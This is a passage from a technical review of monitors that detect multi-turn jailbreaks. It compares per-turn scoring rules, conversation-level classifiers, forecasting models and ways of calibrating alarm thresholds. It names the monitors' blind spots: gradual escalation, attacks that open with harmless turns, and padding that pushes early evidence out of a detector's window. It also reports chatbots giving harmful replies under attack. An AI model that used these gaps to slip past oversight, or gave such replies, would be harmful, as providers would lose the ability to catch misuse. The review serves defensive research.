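Four turns scored 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with two different categories, therefore give a conversation score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.875, which is enough for a block. The repetition bonus can cause a block even without any suspicious phrase. Under the formula, a user who pastes four lightly revised drafts of the same letter would score 0.7.

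The table applies all seven rules to the two example conversations, assuming that all matches belong to one category and no bonus applies. The last column adds 16 turns with a score of 0 to the persistent conversation. The Bayesian row treats the suspicious turns as independent and the clean turns as neutral. The rules use different scales, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Rule | Persistent: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Isolated: 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | Persistent, then 16 clean turns |
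| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Recency-weighted mean | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| At least one | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0, after a peak of 0.80 |
| Bayesian updating | 7.5% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| Peak plus accumulation | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

### How the formula did on 10,654 conversations

Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. Nine attacks were hand-written. The other 579 were synthetic conversations that Corll assembled from suspicious sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts. Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT chats, and had at least three user messages and no turn marked as toxic.

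The formula flagged 534 of the attacks (a recall of 90.8%) and 121 of the harmless conversations (a false-alarm rate of 1.20%). Precision was 81.5%, though it would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than one conversation in 18 is an attack. Many false alarms came from role-play and from fiction with authority figures. Of the 54 missed attacks, 39 used only phrases worth 0.3 and did not use them in every turn. The other 15 began with harmless turns.

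The value of the constant, 0.45, strongly affects recall. When Corll varied it, recall jumped from 77.4% at 0.375 to 89.8% at 0.400, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Recall jumped because an attack that uses one category worth 0.3 in every turn scores 0.3 plus the constant. That total is 0.675 at the lower setting and 0.700, the threshold, at the higher one, so a whole group of attacks reached the threshold at once. Such jumps are likely whenever turn scores can take only a few values, and where they occur depends on the attacks in the test set. Real attacks with a different mix of phrases could produce a jump at a different value of the constant, or no jump.

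The overall result is encouraging for a method that needs so little computation, but it mostly measures how well the formula combines matches. Corll selected attack sentences to fit the program's own categories, so we can learn little from the test about how often real attackers use such phrases. Corll also gives no result for the recency-weighted mean on all 10,654 conversations, so we don't know how much better the new formula is. It is also a little unclear whether the test was independent of the tuning. Corll describes tuning the constants on separate conversations, but the chart of the tuning results lists the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations as the test and has identical results at 0.45.

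Recall was zero on two other collections, one of attacks that escalate gradually in innocuous language and one of social engineering, in which the user manipulates the model much as a con artist manipulates a person. The recency-weighted mean also caught none of these attacks. Corll leaves both collections out of the main results because phrase matching cannot detect the attacks in them. No rule in the table can find harm in a conversation whose turns all score 0, so detecting such attacks requires better turn scores or a model that reads the turns together.

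### Accumulation and length

The formula keeps some of the problems of a mean because the share of suspicious turns is itself an average, although Corll describes the formula's principle as accumulation instead of averaging. A conversation of two turns at 0.5 gets the same score, 0.95, as a conversation of twenty such turns. As the table shows, adding 16 clean turns to the persistent conversation lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.59, below the threshold, even though the earlier evidence is still there.

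This problem is less serious in live use than it looks, because a proxy that checks every request would block the persistent conversation at its second turn, long before the clean turns. A provider that audits finished transcripts can get the same protection by recording the highest score the conversation reached. Neither method helps if a long harmless stretch comes first, as in the 15 missed attacks that opened with harmless turns. Calculating the share over only the most recent turns, perhaps the last ten, would limit how much those harmless turns dilute the score.

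Short conversations have the opposite problem. If one of two turns scores 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, which is high enough to block the request. The false-alarm rate of 1.20% may not reflect this, since the WildChat conversations all had at least three user messages.

Replacing the share with a count of suspicious turns would prevent later turns from lowering the score, but it would also bring back the weakness of the "at least one" rule, because a harmless chat of several hundred turns will contain a few accidental matches. A fixed rule has to discard old evidence, dilute it or let the scores of long conversations drift upwards, and the best compromise depends on what the score is for. If the aim is to find out whether dangerous information has already reached the user, later small talk should not lower the score. Clean turns are relevant evidence, however, if the aim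 is to judge the user's intent. Under the Bayesian rule with a ratio of 0.78 per clean turn, 16 clean turns would reduce the persistent conversation's score from 7.5% to 0.15%, which is right only if the turns are independent.

### Rules that carry past risk forward

Some published systems update a running score with each new turn. Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, made an early proposal of this kind:

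Rₜ = α × Rₜ₋₁ + β × Iₜ + γ × Pₜ

Here Rₜ₋₁ is the previous running score, Iₜ is a language model's rating of the current exchange, and Pₜ adds points for patterns such as a sudden change of topic or language. The system warns the user at a score of 1.65 and blocks the conversation at 2.475.

Kulkarni and Namer work through a single example, in which a user's story about robots turns towards trafficking and evading the police. The first exchange has a rating of 4 and a pattern score of 0.6, which gives a running score of 2.12 and triggers a warning. The next has a rating of 5 and the same pattern score, which raises the running score to 3.256 and triggers a block. If the score starts at zero and the weights sum to one, the weights must be α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2.

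With those weights, a turn keeps 30% of its influence after one further turn and less than 3% after three. Persistence can therefore raise the score to at most 1 / (1 − 0.3) = 1.43 times what a single turn would give. An endless series of exchanges rated 2, with no patterns, would approach 1.43 and never trigger a warning. The worked example also shows little benefit from history, because the second exchange alone would have scored 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.62, which is above the limit for a block.

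Kulkarni and Namer's proposal is best read as a design idea, because they tested the system on attacks written by people but report no overall recall or false-alarm rate. They do report that errors of 10 to 15% in the weights or thresholds can cause too many false alarms or dangerous misses.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, give far more evidence for a different rule. One language-model check rates the current request R from 1 to 5. A separate check decides whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and another decides whether the previous reply may have helped towards harm. The rule combines these signals as

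F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

where H is zero if neither of the two checks on the past has raised a flag, and grows if one or both have. The factor in front of H shrinks as R rises, so history matters most when the current request looks mild. Suppose H is 2. A request with R = 3 then scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, while a request with R = 5 stays at 5.

The system answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with extra safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It adds a penalty when scores have not fallen over three consecutive turns, so equal scores trigger the penalty as well as rising ones. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

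Ma and colleagues tested the system with two automated multi-turn attacks on two small open models. The attacks obtained harmful replies in 73% to 100% of attempts without a defence and in 0.2% to 4.0% with the system in place. The system caught only 18% of attacks on one model and 29% on the other at the first turn, and it first refused most attacks at the second turn. The checks are slow, taking about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card.

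Ma and colleagues found that the exact formula hardly mattered. They replaced H with a weighted sum, a maximum or a geometric mean, and changed how its influence shrinks, and fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded in every version. Removing the check on the conversation's history had a much larger effect, raising the attackers' success rate from 1.6% to 26.1% in one test. The formula itself accumulates little information across turns, because most of the memory comes from a language model that reads the earlier turns.

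The false-alarm results are less complete. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the refusal rate rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%. But XSTest uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the system would cut off a long harmless conversation. Because refusal is permanent, the rule acts as a maximum over time, and each additional turn brings another chance of a mistake that the user cannot undo. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict for general-purpose chatbots.

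## Models that score the whole conversation

To detect harm that does not show up in the turn scores, providers can switch to models that receive the conversation itself or measurements of how it is changing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar change for AI agents, from checking single actions to monitoring whole trajectories.

### A definition of accumulated risk

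Mishra and colleagues formally define the harm that turn-by-turn checks miss, and they call it conversational risk accumulation. Let g be a scorer that receives only the current turn, and G one that also receives the earlier turns. A conversation shows accumulation if

- the conversation as a whole violates a policy,
- g stays below the turn threshold τ on every turn, and
- G reaches the conversation threshold θ on at least one turn.

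Whether a conversation shows accumulation therefore depends on the turn scorer. Suppose a user asks five technical questions that together yield a forbidden procedure. With τ at 0.5 and a highest turn score of 0.3, the conversation shows accumulation. It no longer does if the provider switches to a better turn classifier that scores the last question 0.6.

The condition on G is also weak, because a scorer that gives every conversation the maximum score would meet it. To be useful, G must also stay below θ on harmless conversations, and only tests can show whether it does.

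### Three signals and their weighted sum

Mishra and colleagues build G from three signals. Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. A program converts the opening request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and does the same with a summary of the conversation at turn t:

S₁(t) = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

The result is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Any change of subject raises it, even a harmless one.

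The build-up signal tracks what the chatbot's replies disclose about each person, organisation or place. Every type of fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. For a single person, the signal is

S₂ = (weight of disclosed facts / weight of all facts on the list) × (share of facts disclosed)²

Suppose the list has six facts: name and employer (0.05 each), role (0.10), location and schedule (0.20 each) and contact details (0.35). After the chatbot has disclosed the name, employer and role, S₂ is 0.20/0.95 × (3/6)² = 0.05. Location and schedule raise it to 0.44, and contact details raise it to 1. The square makes the facts that complete a profile count for much more than the first few.

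The last signal rises when the chatbot refuses less and less. A word list marks replies that refuse or hedge, and the program fits a straight line to these marks over a window of about six turns:

S₃(t) = −slope of the refusal line

The paper is inconsistent about whether a refusal counts as 1 or 0, but the signal has the intended direction only if a refusal counts as 1. If the chatbot never refused, the slope is zero and the signal is uninformative.

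The conversation score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × C

where C rescales S₃ to between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning no change in refusals. The suggested warning level is 0.45. If the user in the example has five of the six facts, drift is 0.6 and refusals have not changed, the score is 0.105 + 0.198 + 0.10 = 0.40. The sixth fact raises it to 0.66, so the warning comes only once the profile is complete. A fall in refusals alone can never trigger this warning, because it adds at most 0.20.

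### How the weighted sum did

To test the signals, Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 artificial conversations. A program filled in templates for three kinds of attack: splitting a forbidden request into parts, wearing down the chatbot's refusals, and collecting facts about a target. Half of the conversations are harmful, and each is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Every conversation has eight user messages, so a program that counts messages does no better than guessing.

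The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598 on the 240 test conversations. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

Most of the failure came from attacks that collect facts. Within that kind, the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing, compared with 0.985 for split requests and 1.000 for worn-down refusals. The harmful fact-collecting conversations concern invented people, while their harmless counterparts discuss historical figures such as Marie Curie. The name-recognition software found more names in the harmless conversations, so the build-up signal was higher there. This is partly a flaw of the test set, but real users also ask about famous people.

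Better weights helped only somewhat. On a later version with five kinds of attack, the default weights gave an AUROC of 0.523. A search over other weights raised it to 0.784, and the best combination put 95% of the weight on refusals.

### A network trained on the same signals

CRA-Net is a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters that replaces the weighted sum. For each turn, it takes eight numbers as input: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned people and places, an estimate of whether the chatbot refused, and the score of an ordinary turn-level filter. It updates its memory after every turn and outputs a probability that the conversation is harmful. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn that drift matters more when sensitive information is also building up.

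During training, every turn of a harmful conversation is labeled harmful, even an innocent opening question, although later turns carry more weight. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a paper on companion chatbots, uses more precise labels for its detector. It makes two examples from each harmful conversation, a safe one that stops just before the first offending reply and an unsafe one that includes it. These labels teach a model where the harm begins, but they also teach it that everything before that point is safe, so they are poorly suited to early warning.

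Mishra and colleagues also tried to stop CRA-Net from relying on conversation length. A second network predicts the number of turns from CRA-Net's memory, and training adjusts the memory to make this prediction less accurate.

CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993 on CRA-Bench. But when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates, CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.829 overall and to 0.417 on split requests. Some of the original result must have come from traces that the fixed wording left in the eight numbers. A variant that also hides the kind of attack from the memory had an AUROC of 0.919 on both the original and the paraphrased templates.

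Unfamiliar attacks are a bigger problem. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on two of three kinds of attack and tested it on the third, the AUROC was 1.000 for attacks that wear down refusals, 0.447 for those that split up a request and 0.000 for those that collect facts. When they trained it on four kinds and paraphrased the text, the average AUROC on the kind left out was 0.628. They conclude that CRA-Net should score only the kinds of conversation it was trained for.

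The results for the recommended setting look much better, but I would not rely on them. At a threshold of 0.492, the variant that hides the kind of attack caught every harmful test conversation, with no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary chats. But the scores lie so close together that the same model flagged all 1,000 chats at a threshold of 0.476. The reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% as the threshold goes up, which is impossible on a fixed set of conversations.

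### Guard models and judges with the full transcript

Guard models, such as Llama Guard 3, are safety classifiers built from language models. Llama Guard 3 originally scored individual messages. *TRACE* (2026) adapts it by giving it the whole conversation and asking whether the last message is safe. Under its instructions, a message that looks benign on its own counts as unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm. Such a model reads the conversation's text, while CRA-Net receives only eight numbers per turn.

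Full-transcript models scored almost perfectly on CRA-Bench. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, had an AUROC of 1.000 on both the original and paraphrased versions. On the version with five kinds of attack, the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.996 and 0.992. Both guard models are small, with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters respectively, and neither was trained on CRA-Bench.

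These results suggest that the harm in CRA-Bench is fairly easy to spot in the text. One of the two kinds of attack added for the larger version places a harmful request between long harmless passages, and a good turn classifier might catch it. Mishra and colleagues don't report how a turn-by-turn safety classifier performs on the benchmark, so it is unclear how many of the conversations meet their condition that every turn's score stays low.

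Developers can also train a classifier specifically for long conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the security company Zscaler. To save computation, the classifier first processes and summarizes each message separately. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, this takes 1.6 million comparisons per layer, versus about 37.7 million for comparing every token with every other. A second, smaller model then compares the 24 summaries and can look up individual words for more detail.

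On 14,038 conversations, the classifier had a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 92.1%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.94. This was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's score, and the classifier raised half as many false alarms. Detection got much worse when Hu and colleagues replaced the second stage with a plain average of the summaries, so the relations between messages carry information. However, the classifier keeps only the latest 24 messages (12 turns), so an attacker could push early evidence out of range with 12 harmless turns.

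More context does not help every detector. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that measures how a model's parameters would have to change to make it comply with a text, and compares this with the typical change for unsafe requests. On 537 attacks written by people, the AUROC was 0.810 when the detector scored each user message alone and took the maximum, but 0.738 when it scored all user messages together, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal. With a different underlying model, scoring the messages together gave the higher AUROC (0.591, compared with 0.561), but both results were close to guessing.

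This detector received no chatbot replies, but in successful attacks with Crescendo, a method that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, the harmful content usually appeared in the reply. On these attacks, the detector's AUROC was 0.502 for single messages and 0.316 for all user messages together. Llama Guard 3 also did worse than guessing when Sheta and colleagues gave it only the user's messages.

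### Test data that give the answer away

A high AUROC on the CoSafe conversations can be misleading because message count alone separates the two groups perfectly. The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999, but when Mishra and colleagues applied its CoSafe threshold to 120 ordinary chats, it flagged all of them. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the full text, had an AUROC of only 0.659. However, many conversations in the comparison group are direct attacks, so a judge that correctly rates both groups as harmful still gets a low AUROC.

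They then designed a test without this flaw. They trained CRA-Net only on paraphrased CRA-Bench conversations and tested it on 750 harmful conversations from CoSafe and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared. Every conversation had three user messages.

| Method | CRA-Bench, original | CRA-Bench, paraphrased | CoSafe against ShareGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
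| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 | not reported | 0.996 (five kinds of attack) | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard | not reported | 0.992 (five kinds of attack) | 0.997 |

The harmful conversations are mostly machine-written, although Mishra and colleagues describe them as human-written. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *CoSafe* that they took single harmful prompts from an existing collection and had GPT-4 expand each one into a conversation that ends with the attack question. They edited by hand only where GPT-4's safety mechanisms interfered.

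The test also draws all its harmful conversations from one source and all its harmless ones from another, a weakness much like the one it was meant to remove. The number of user messages is equal, but topics, writing style and reply length can still differ, and reply length is one of CRA-Net's inputs. CRA-Net had not trained on either source, so it could not have learned the difference directly, but it would still benefit if harmful conversations in CRA-Bench happened to resemble CoSafe in some irrelevant way.

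The weighted sum's AUROC of 0.063 shows how easy the two sources are to tell apart. It ranked almost every pair backwards, so reversing the score would give 0.937, which is higher than CRA-Net's 0.919. But the reversed score would mainly give high scores to chats that stay on one topic, since drift is higher in the more varied ShareGPT chats. CRA-Net's AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm. A fairer test would use conversations that GPT-4 expanded from harmless prompts in the same way as the comparison group.

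CRA-Net also did poorly at the threshold chosen in advance to catch 90% of harmful conversations on synthetic data. Here it caught 20.7% of harmful conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%.

Qwen3Guard's result is more convincing because it also did well on CRA-Bench, where both classes come from the same generator. However, the paper reports a false-alarm rate of 100% at 90% recall for Qwen3Guard, while its reported AUROC of 0.997 implies a rate of at most 3%, so one of these figures must be wrong. Llama Guard 3's fall from 0.996 to 0.695 shows that even a model that reads the full text may not do as well on other conversations as it does on synthetic ones.

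The choice of harmless conversations can matter as much as the choice of attacks. When Sheta and colleagues kept the attacks fixed but replaced synthetic harmless chats with real ones from WildChat, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.76. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones. The synthetic chats were shorter, so both length and style probably contributed to the drop.

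### Forecasting when harm will appear

The detectors so far estimate whether a conversation is harmful. Recast, which Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced in July 2026, estimates when harm will first appear. After each turn it gives a probability that the first harmful reply will come exactly one, two or three turns later, and a probability that it will come after that or never. The warning score is the chance of harm within three turns:

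warning score = P(1) + P(2) + P(3) = 1 − P(later or never)

Recast first converts each turn into a list of 1,024 numbers. It then uses the current turn to retrieve related information from recent turns and from a memory of the older conversation. It combines this information into a description of the current state and calculates how that state has changed since the previous turn. A neural network processes the sequence of states and changes, without access to later turns, and outputs the four probabilities.

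In an example about car theft, the user spends four turns asking about theft trends and anti-theft devices, and Recast gives a 90% probability to "later or never". On turn 5, the user asks whether gaps between these devices leave some cars exposed. The probability of harm becomes 2% for the next turn, 41% for two turns ahead and 42% for three turns ahead, which gives a warning score of 0.85. The chatbot gives detailed help with theft on turn 7, two turns after the warning.

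Lin and colleagues built a dataset of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations. They took the harmful ones from public collections of automated attacks and used a language model to insert extra turns to even out the lengths. To make the harmless ones, they used language models to find the turns that made each attack possible and rewrite them to serve a safe aim, such as prevention. People checked 1,000 responses and agreed with the original labels in over 86% of cases.

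At a warning threshold of 0.5, Recast warned before the first harmful reply in 88.3% of harmful conversations, on average 2.41 turns ahead. It raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. A standard neural network of the same size had nearly the same warning rate, 87.4%, but a false-alarm rate of 17.9%. Recast's more complicated design therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

Results varied with the topic and length of the conversation. Recast warned in 77.1% of cases of chemical and biological harm, with 4.5% false alarms, and in 94.3% of cases of privacy violations, with 24.6% false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 5.3% for conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% for those of eight turns or more. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 increased the average lead to 3.32 turns but raised false alarms to 18.6%.

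The harmless twins are useful because they match the attacks in topic and approximate length, but they may contain other clues that distinguish them from the attacks. In the harmless version of the car theft conversation, the chatbot refuses several questions about how thieves exploit weaknesses. Recast receives the chatbot's replies, so it could lower its forecast just because of the earlier refusals.

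A test against live attacks gave much weaker results. Lin and colleagues ran four automated attack methods against three chatbots and ended each conversation when Recast raised an alarm. The attack success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. If Recast had stopped 88.3% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Unfamiliar attacks explain only part of the gap, because even for the two methods represented in the training data, the rate fell only from 62.2% to 36.6%.

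In this test, Recast did about as well as the history-aware system of Ma and colleagues, against which 45.7% of attacks succeeded. Adding Qwen3Guard to Recast reduced the attack success rate to 40.4%. When Ma and colleagues tested their own system, at most 4.0% of attacks succeeded.

The probabilities also depend on the share of harmful conversations in the training data, which was half. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and nothing else changes, a warning score of 0.85 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.6%. A provider would have to recalibrate the forecasts on its own traffic before presenting them as probabilities.

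### What the first turns reveal

Early warning requires a signal in the opening turns. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) looked for one in the path a conversation takes through embedding space. They had a language model carry out 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four chatbots and measured features such as the path's total length and how directly it moved from start to end. They then used a simple classifier to predict whether each attack would succeed.

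The AUROC was 0.991, but almost all of it came from conversation length. Successful attacks ended as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the inputs changed nothing, because the path gets longer with every turn and so still indicates how many turns there were.

Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the embedding and classifier. It was 0.61 with only the first two turns. Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four.

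They estimate how much of the original result was due to length with a standard model in which scores follow bell curves:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and 0.700 gives d = 0.74. If length and shape are independent, their squared distances add, so length accounts for 1 − 0.74² / 3.35² = 95% of the separation. This estimate is rough because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations.

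The remaining signal is real but weak, and the classifier's task is narrower than what a provider would usually need. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the classifier separates successful attacks from failed ones and was never tested on harmless chats. This also makes the comparison with Llama Guard 4 somewhat unfair, since that model checks for harmful content and does not predict whether an attack will work.

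Cutting the conversations to equal length also removed most of the successful attacks. Of about 5,240 successful attacks, only about 640 lasted six turns or more. The result for the first two turns therefore describes the slowest 12% of successful attacks and may not hold for faster ones.

### Computing costs and explanations for reviewers

The table gives each method's reported computing requirements and what it can show a human reviewer. The developers used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

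| Method | Reported cost | What a reviewer can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 73 ms per turn at 8 turns, 1,743 ms at 128 | The exact contribution of each signal |
| CRA-Net | The same signals, plus 0.2 ms per 8-turn conversation | An estimated contribution for each input |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84 ms for an 8-turn transcript | A verdict and a harm category |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1 to 3 seconds and about $0.0003 per conversation | A verdict, with reasons if the instructions ask for them |
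| Recast | 48 ms per turn | A forecast by turn, and the effect of removing earlier turns |

CRA-Net itself runs in a fraction of a millisecond, but calculating its inputs for one turn takes almost as long as running Llama Guard 3 on a whole eight-turn transcript. The time per turn also rises as the conversation gets longer, because the program recalculates the inputs over the entire conversation.

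At the price Mishra and colleagues give, using GPT-4o-mini to judge a million finished conversations once would cost about $300. Many providers could afford that, although Mishra and colleagues consider the judge too slow and expensive to use even at moderate scale. Running it after every turn would cost several times more, and some providers may not want to send private chats to another company.

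The weighted sum is the easiest to explain. Mishra and colleagues propose attaching a certificate to each flagged conversation. In their example, a score of 0.61 combines 0.28 from drift, 0.22 from build-up and 0.11 from falling refusals, and the certificate names the confidential project that came up. A reviewer can check each of these against the transcript. But the explanation is only as good as the score, and a reviewer can infer little about harm from a change of topic.

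For CRA-Net, the provider would have to estimate how much each input contributed to the score. Even an accurate estimate would only describe the effect of quantities such as drift and reply length. The path features in Ozmen and Majumdar's study are even harder to connect to anything a user wrote. For example, one of the most useful is the longest run of falling values in a single dimension of the embedding.

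A judge can quote turns to explain its verdict, which gives the reviewer somewhere to start reading, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the score. Removing turns is a more direct check. In the car theft example, Lin and colleagues removed one earlier turn at a time and ran Recast again. Without turn 1, the warning score at turn 5 fell only from 0.85 to 0.72, but without turn 3, which linked particular car models to theft methods, it fell to 0.004. A reviewer could read turns 3 and 5 first and decide whether together they justify the alarm. The check needs one extra run per earlier turn, or about 0.2 seconds here, and it works for any model that scores a transcript.

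## Setting the alarm threshold for a conversation

The provider must choose a threshold at which a conversation's score triggers an alarm. A threshold chosen by testing the detector on single turns will, like the maximum rule, flag too many harmless conversations if the monitor applies it after every turn. If it flags 1% of harmless turns, it would flag 39.5% of harmless conversations with 50 independent turns.

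Real turns are rarely independent, so the true figure could be quite different. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if the false-alarm rate is p per turn, the rate for n turns can be anywhere between p and n × p. Here that means between 1% and 50%, and more data on single turns would not narrow the range. A provider that wanted to be sure of a 1% rate per conversation would need a rate of 0.02% per turn, which could be 50 times stricter than necessary and would miss more harm. It is better to set the error rate for whole conversations from the start.

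### Calibrating a single threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a simple rule. After each turn, a separate model such as Llama Guard estimates the probability that the conversation so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ, which is the same for every turn.

A conversation therefore triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ. This means that each conversation contributes one number to the calibration, however many turns it has, and the number already reflects the repeated checks. The provider collects n harmless conversations, records the lowest score of each, and picks the highest λ for which

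n/(n + 1) × share of these conversations flagged + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target false-alarm rate

The formula comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Its last term counts the next, unseen conversation as if it were a false alarm. If the monitor flags k of the n conversations, the condition simplifies to

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

With 199 harmless conversations and a target of 5%, k + 1 can be at most 10, so the monitor may flag at most nine of them. This works because a new harmless conversation from the same source is equally likely to have any rank when all 200 are ranked by their lowest score. The monitor flags the new one only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

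This argument doesn't depend on how good the scores are or how the turns are related. A detector that guesses at random gets the same guarantee, but it won't catch much harm.

Low targets require a lot of data. For a target of 0.1%, 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.001 even if no conversations are flagged, so the provider needs at least 999 harmless conversations. With exactly 999, the lowest score determines the threshold. If a reviewer has mislabelled a single harmful conversation as harmless, the threshold could be so low that the monitor misses most harm.

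A provider that worries more about missed harm can instead calibrate on harmful conversations and choose the lowest threshold that misses few enough of them. This gives a guarantee on recall but not on false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on solutions to maths problems, where a low rate of missed errors came with a high rate of false alarms.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

The 5% false-alarm rate in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the provider might have collected, but the provider has only one. If the monitor flags nine of 199 conversations, there is a 46% chance that its true false-alarm rate is above 5%. The true rate would usually lie between about 2.4% and 8.4%.

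Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, describe a stricter version. The provider chooses a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, calculates an upper confidence bound on the true false-alarm rate for each threshold, and picks the highest threshold whose bound is within the target. For yes-or-no outcomes such as alarms, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. The monitor may then flag k of the n conversations if

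P(k or fewer alarms in n conversations, if the true rate equals the target) ≤ δ

Suppose δ is 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the monitor would flag four or fewer of 199 conversations 2.7% of the time, and five or fewer 6.4% of the time. Because 6.4% exceeds δ, the monitor may flag at most four, compared with nine under the average guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues use a more general bound that would allow only three here, so their high-probability monitor is slightly more conservative than necessary.

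The table shows the smallest number of harmless conversations that allows any threshold at all.

| Target false-alarm rate | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

### Accumulating evidence as a bet

The single threshold has no memory of its own. If ten scores in a row are just above λ, the monitor stays silent. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, propose a rule that accumulates evidence. They designed it to detect when an AI agent is going to fail a task, but it applies equally to harmful conversations. After turn t, the monitor computes

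M = probability of the scores so far in a harmful conversation / probability of the same scores in a harmless one

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain such ratios in terms of betting in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022). A gambler starts with 1 euro and, at every turn, bets the whole fortune that the conversation is harmful, at odds that are fair if it is harmless. Gains and losses therefore multiply. In a harmless conversation, the gambler makes no money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of harm.

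The fortune M is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it. Ville's inequality limits the chance that M ever reaches 1/α in a harmless conversation to at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when M reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, regardless of the conversation's length.

If turns are independent and have the likelihood ratios from the earlier Bayesian example, a suspicious turn multiplies the fortune M by 3 and a clean turn multiplies it by 0.78. In a harmless conversation, where 10% of turns are suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three suspicious turns in a row bring M to 27 and trigger an alarm. If three clean turns come first, M drops to 0.47, and it then takes four suspicious turns in a row to trigger an alarm.

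This is the same multiplication as in Bayesian updating, but without the starting odds. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a conversation that triggers an alarm at M = 20 has only a 2% chance of being harmful, not 95%.

The guarantee at 1/α also requires the true ratio, which nobody knows. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it with a simple classifier for each step, trained on labelled examples, but estimation errors can break the guarantee. They therefore prefer to calibrate the alarm level by recording the highest value of M in each successful run and choosing the level with the binomial bound. The two methods calibrate in nearly the same way, differing mainly in whether they use the worst single score or the highest accumulated evidence.

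### Results on red-teaming conversations

Schirmer and colleagues compared both approaches on conversations in which testers tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot. The labels were the testers' ratings of whether each attack had succeeded. All monitors used the same signal, Llama Guard's estimate of whether the conversation so far was safe.

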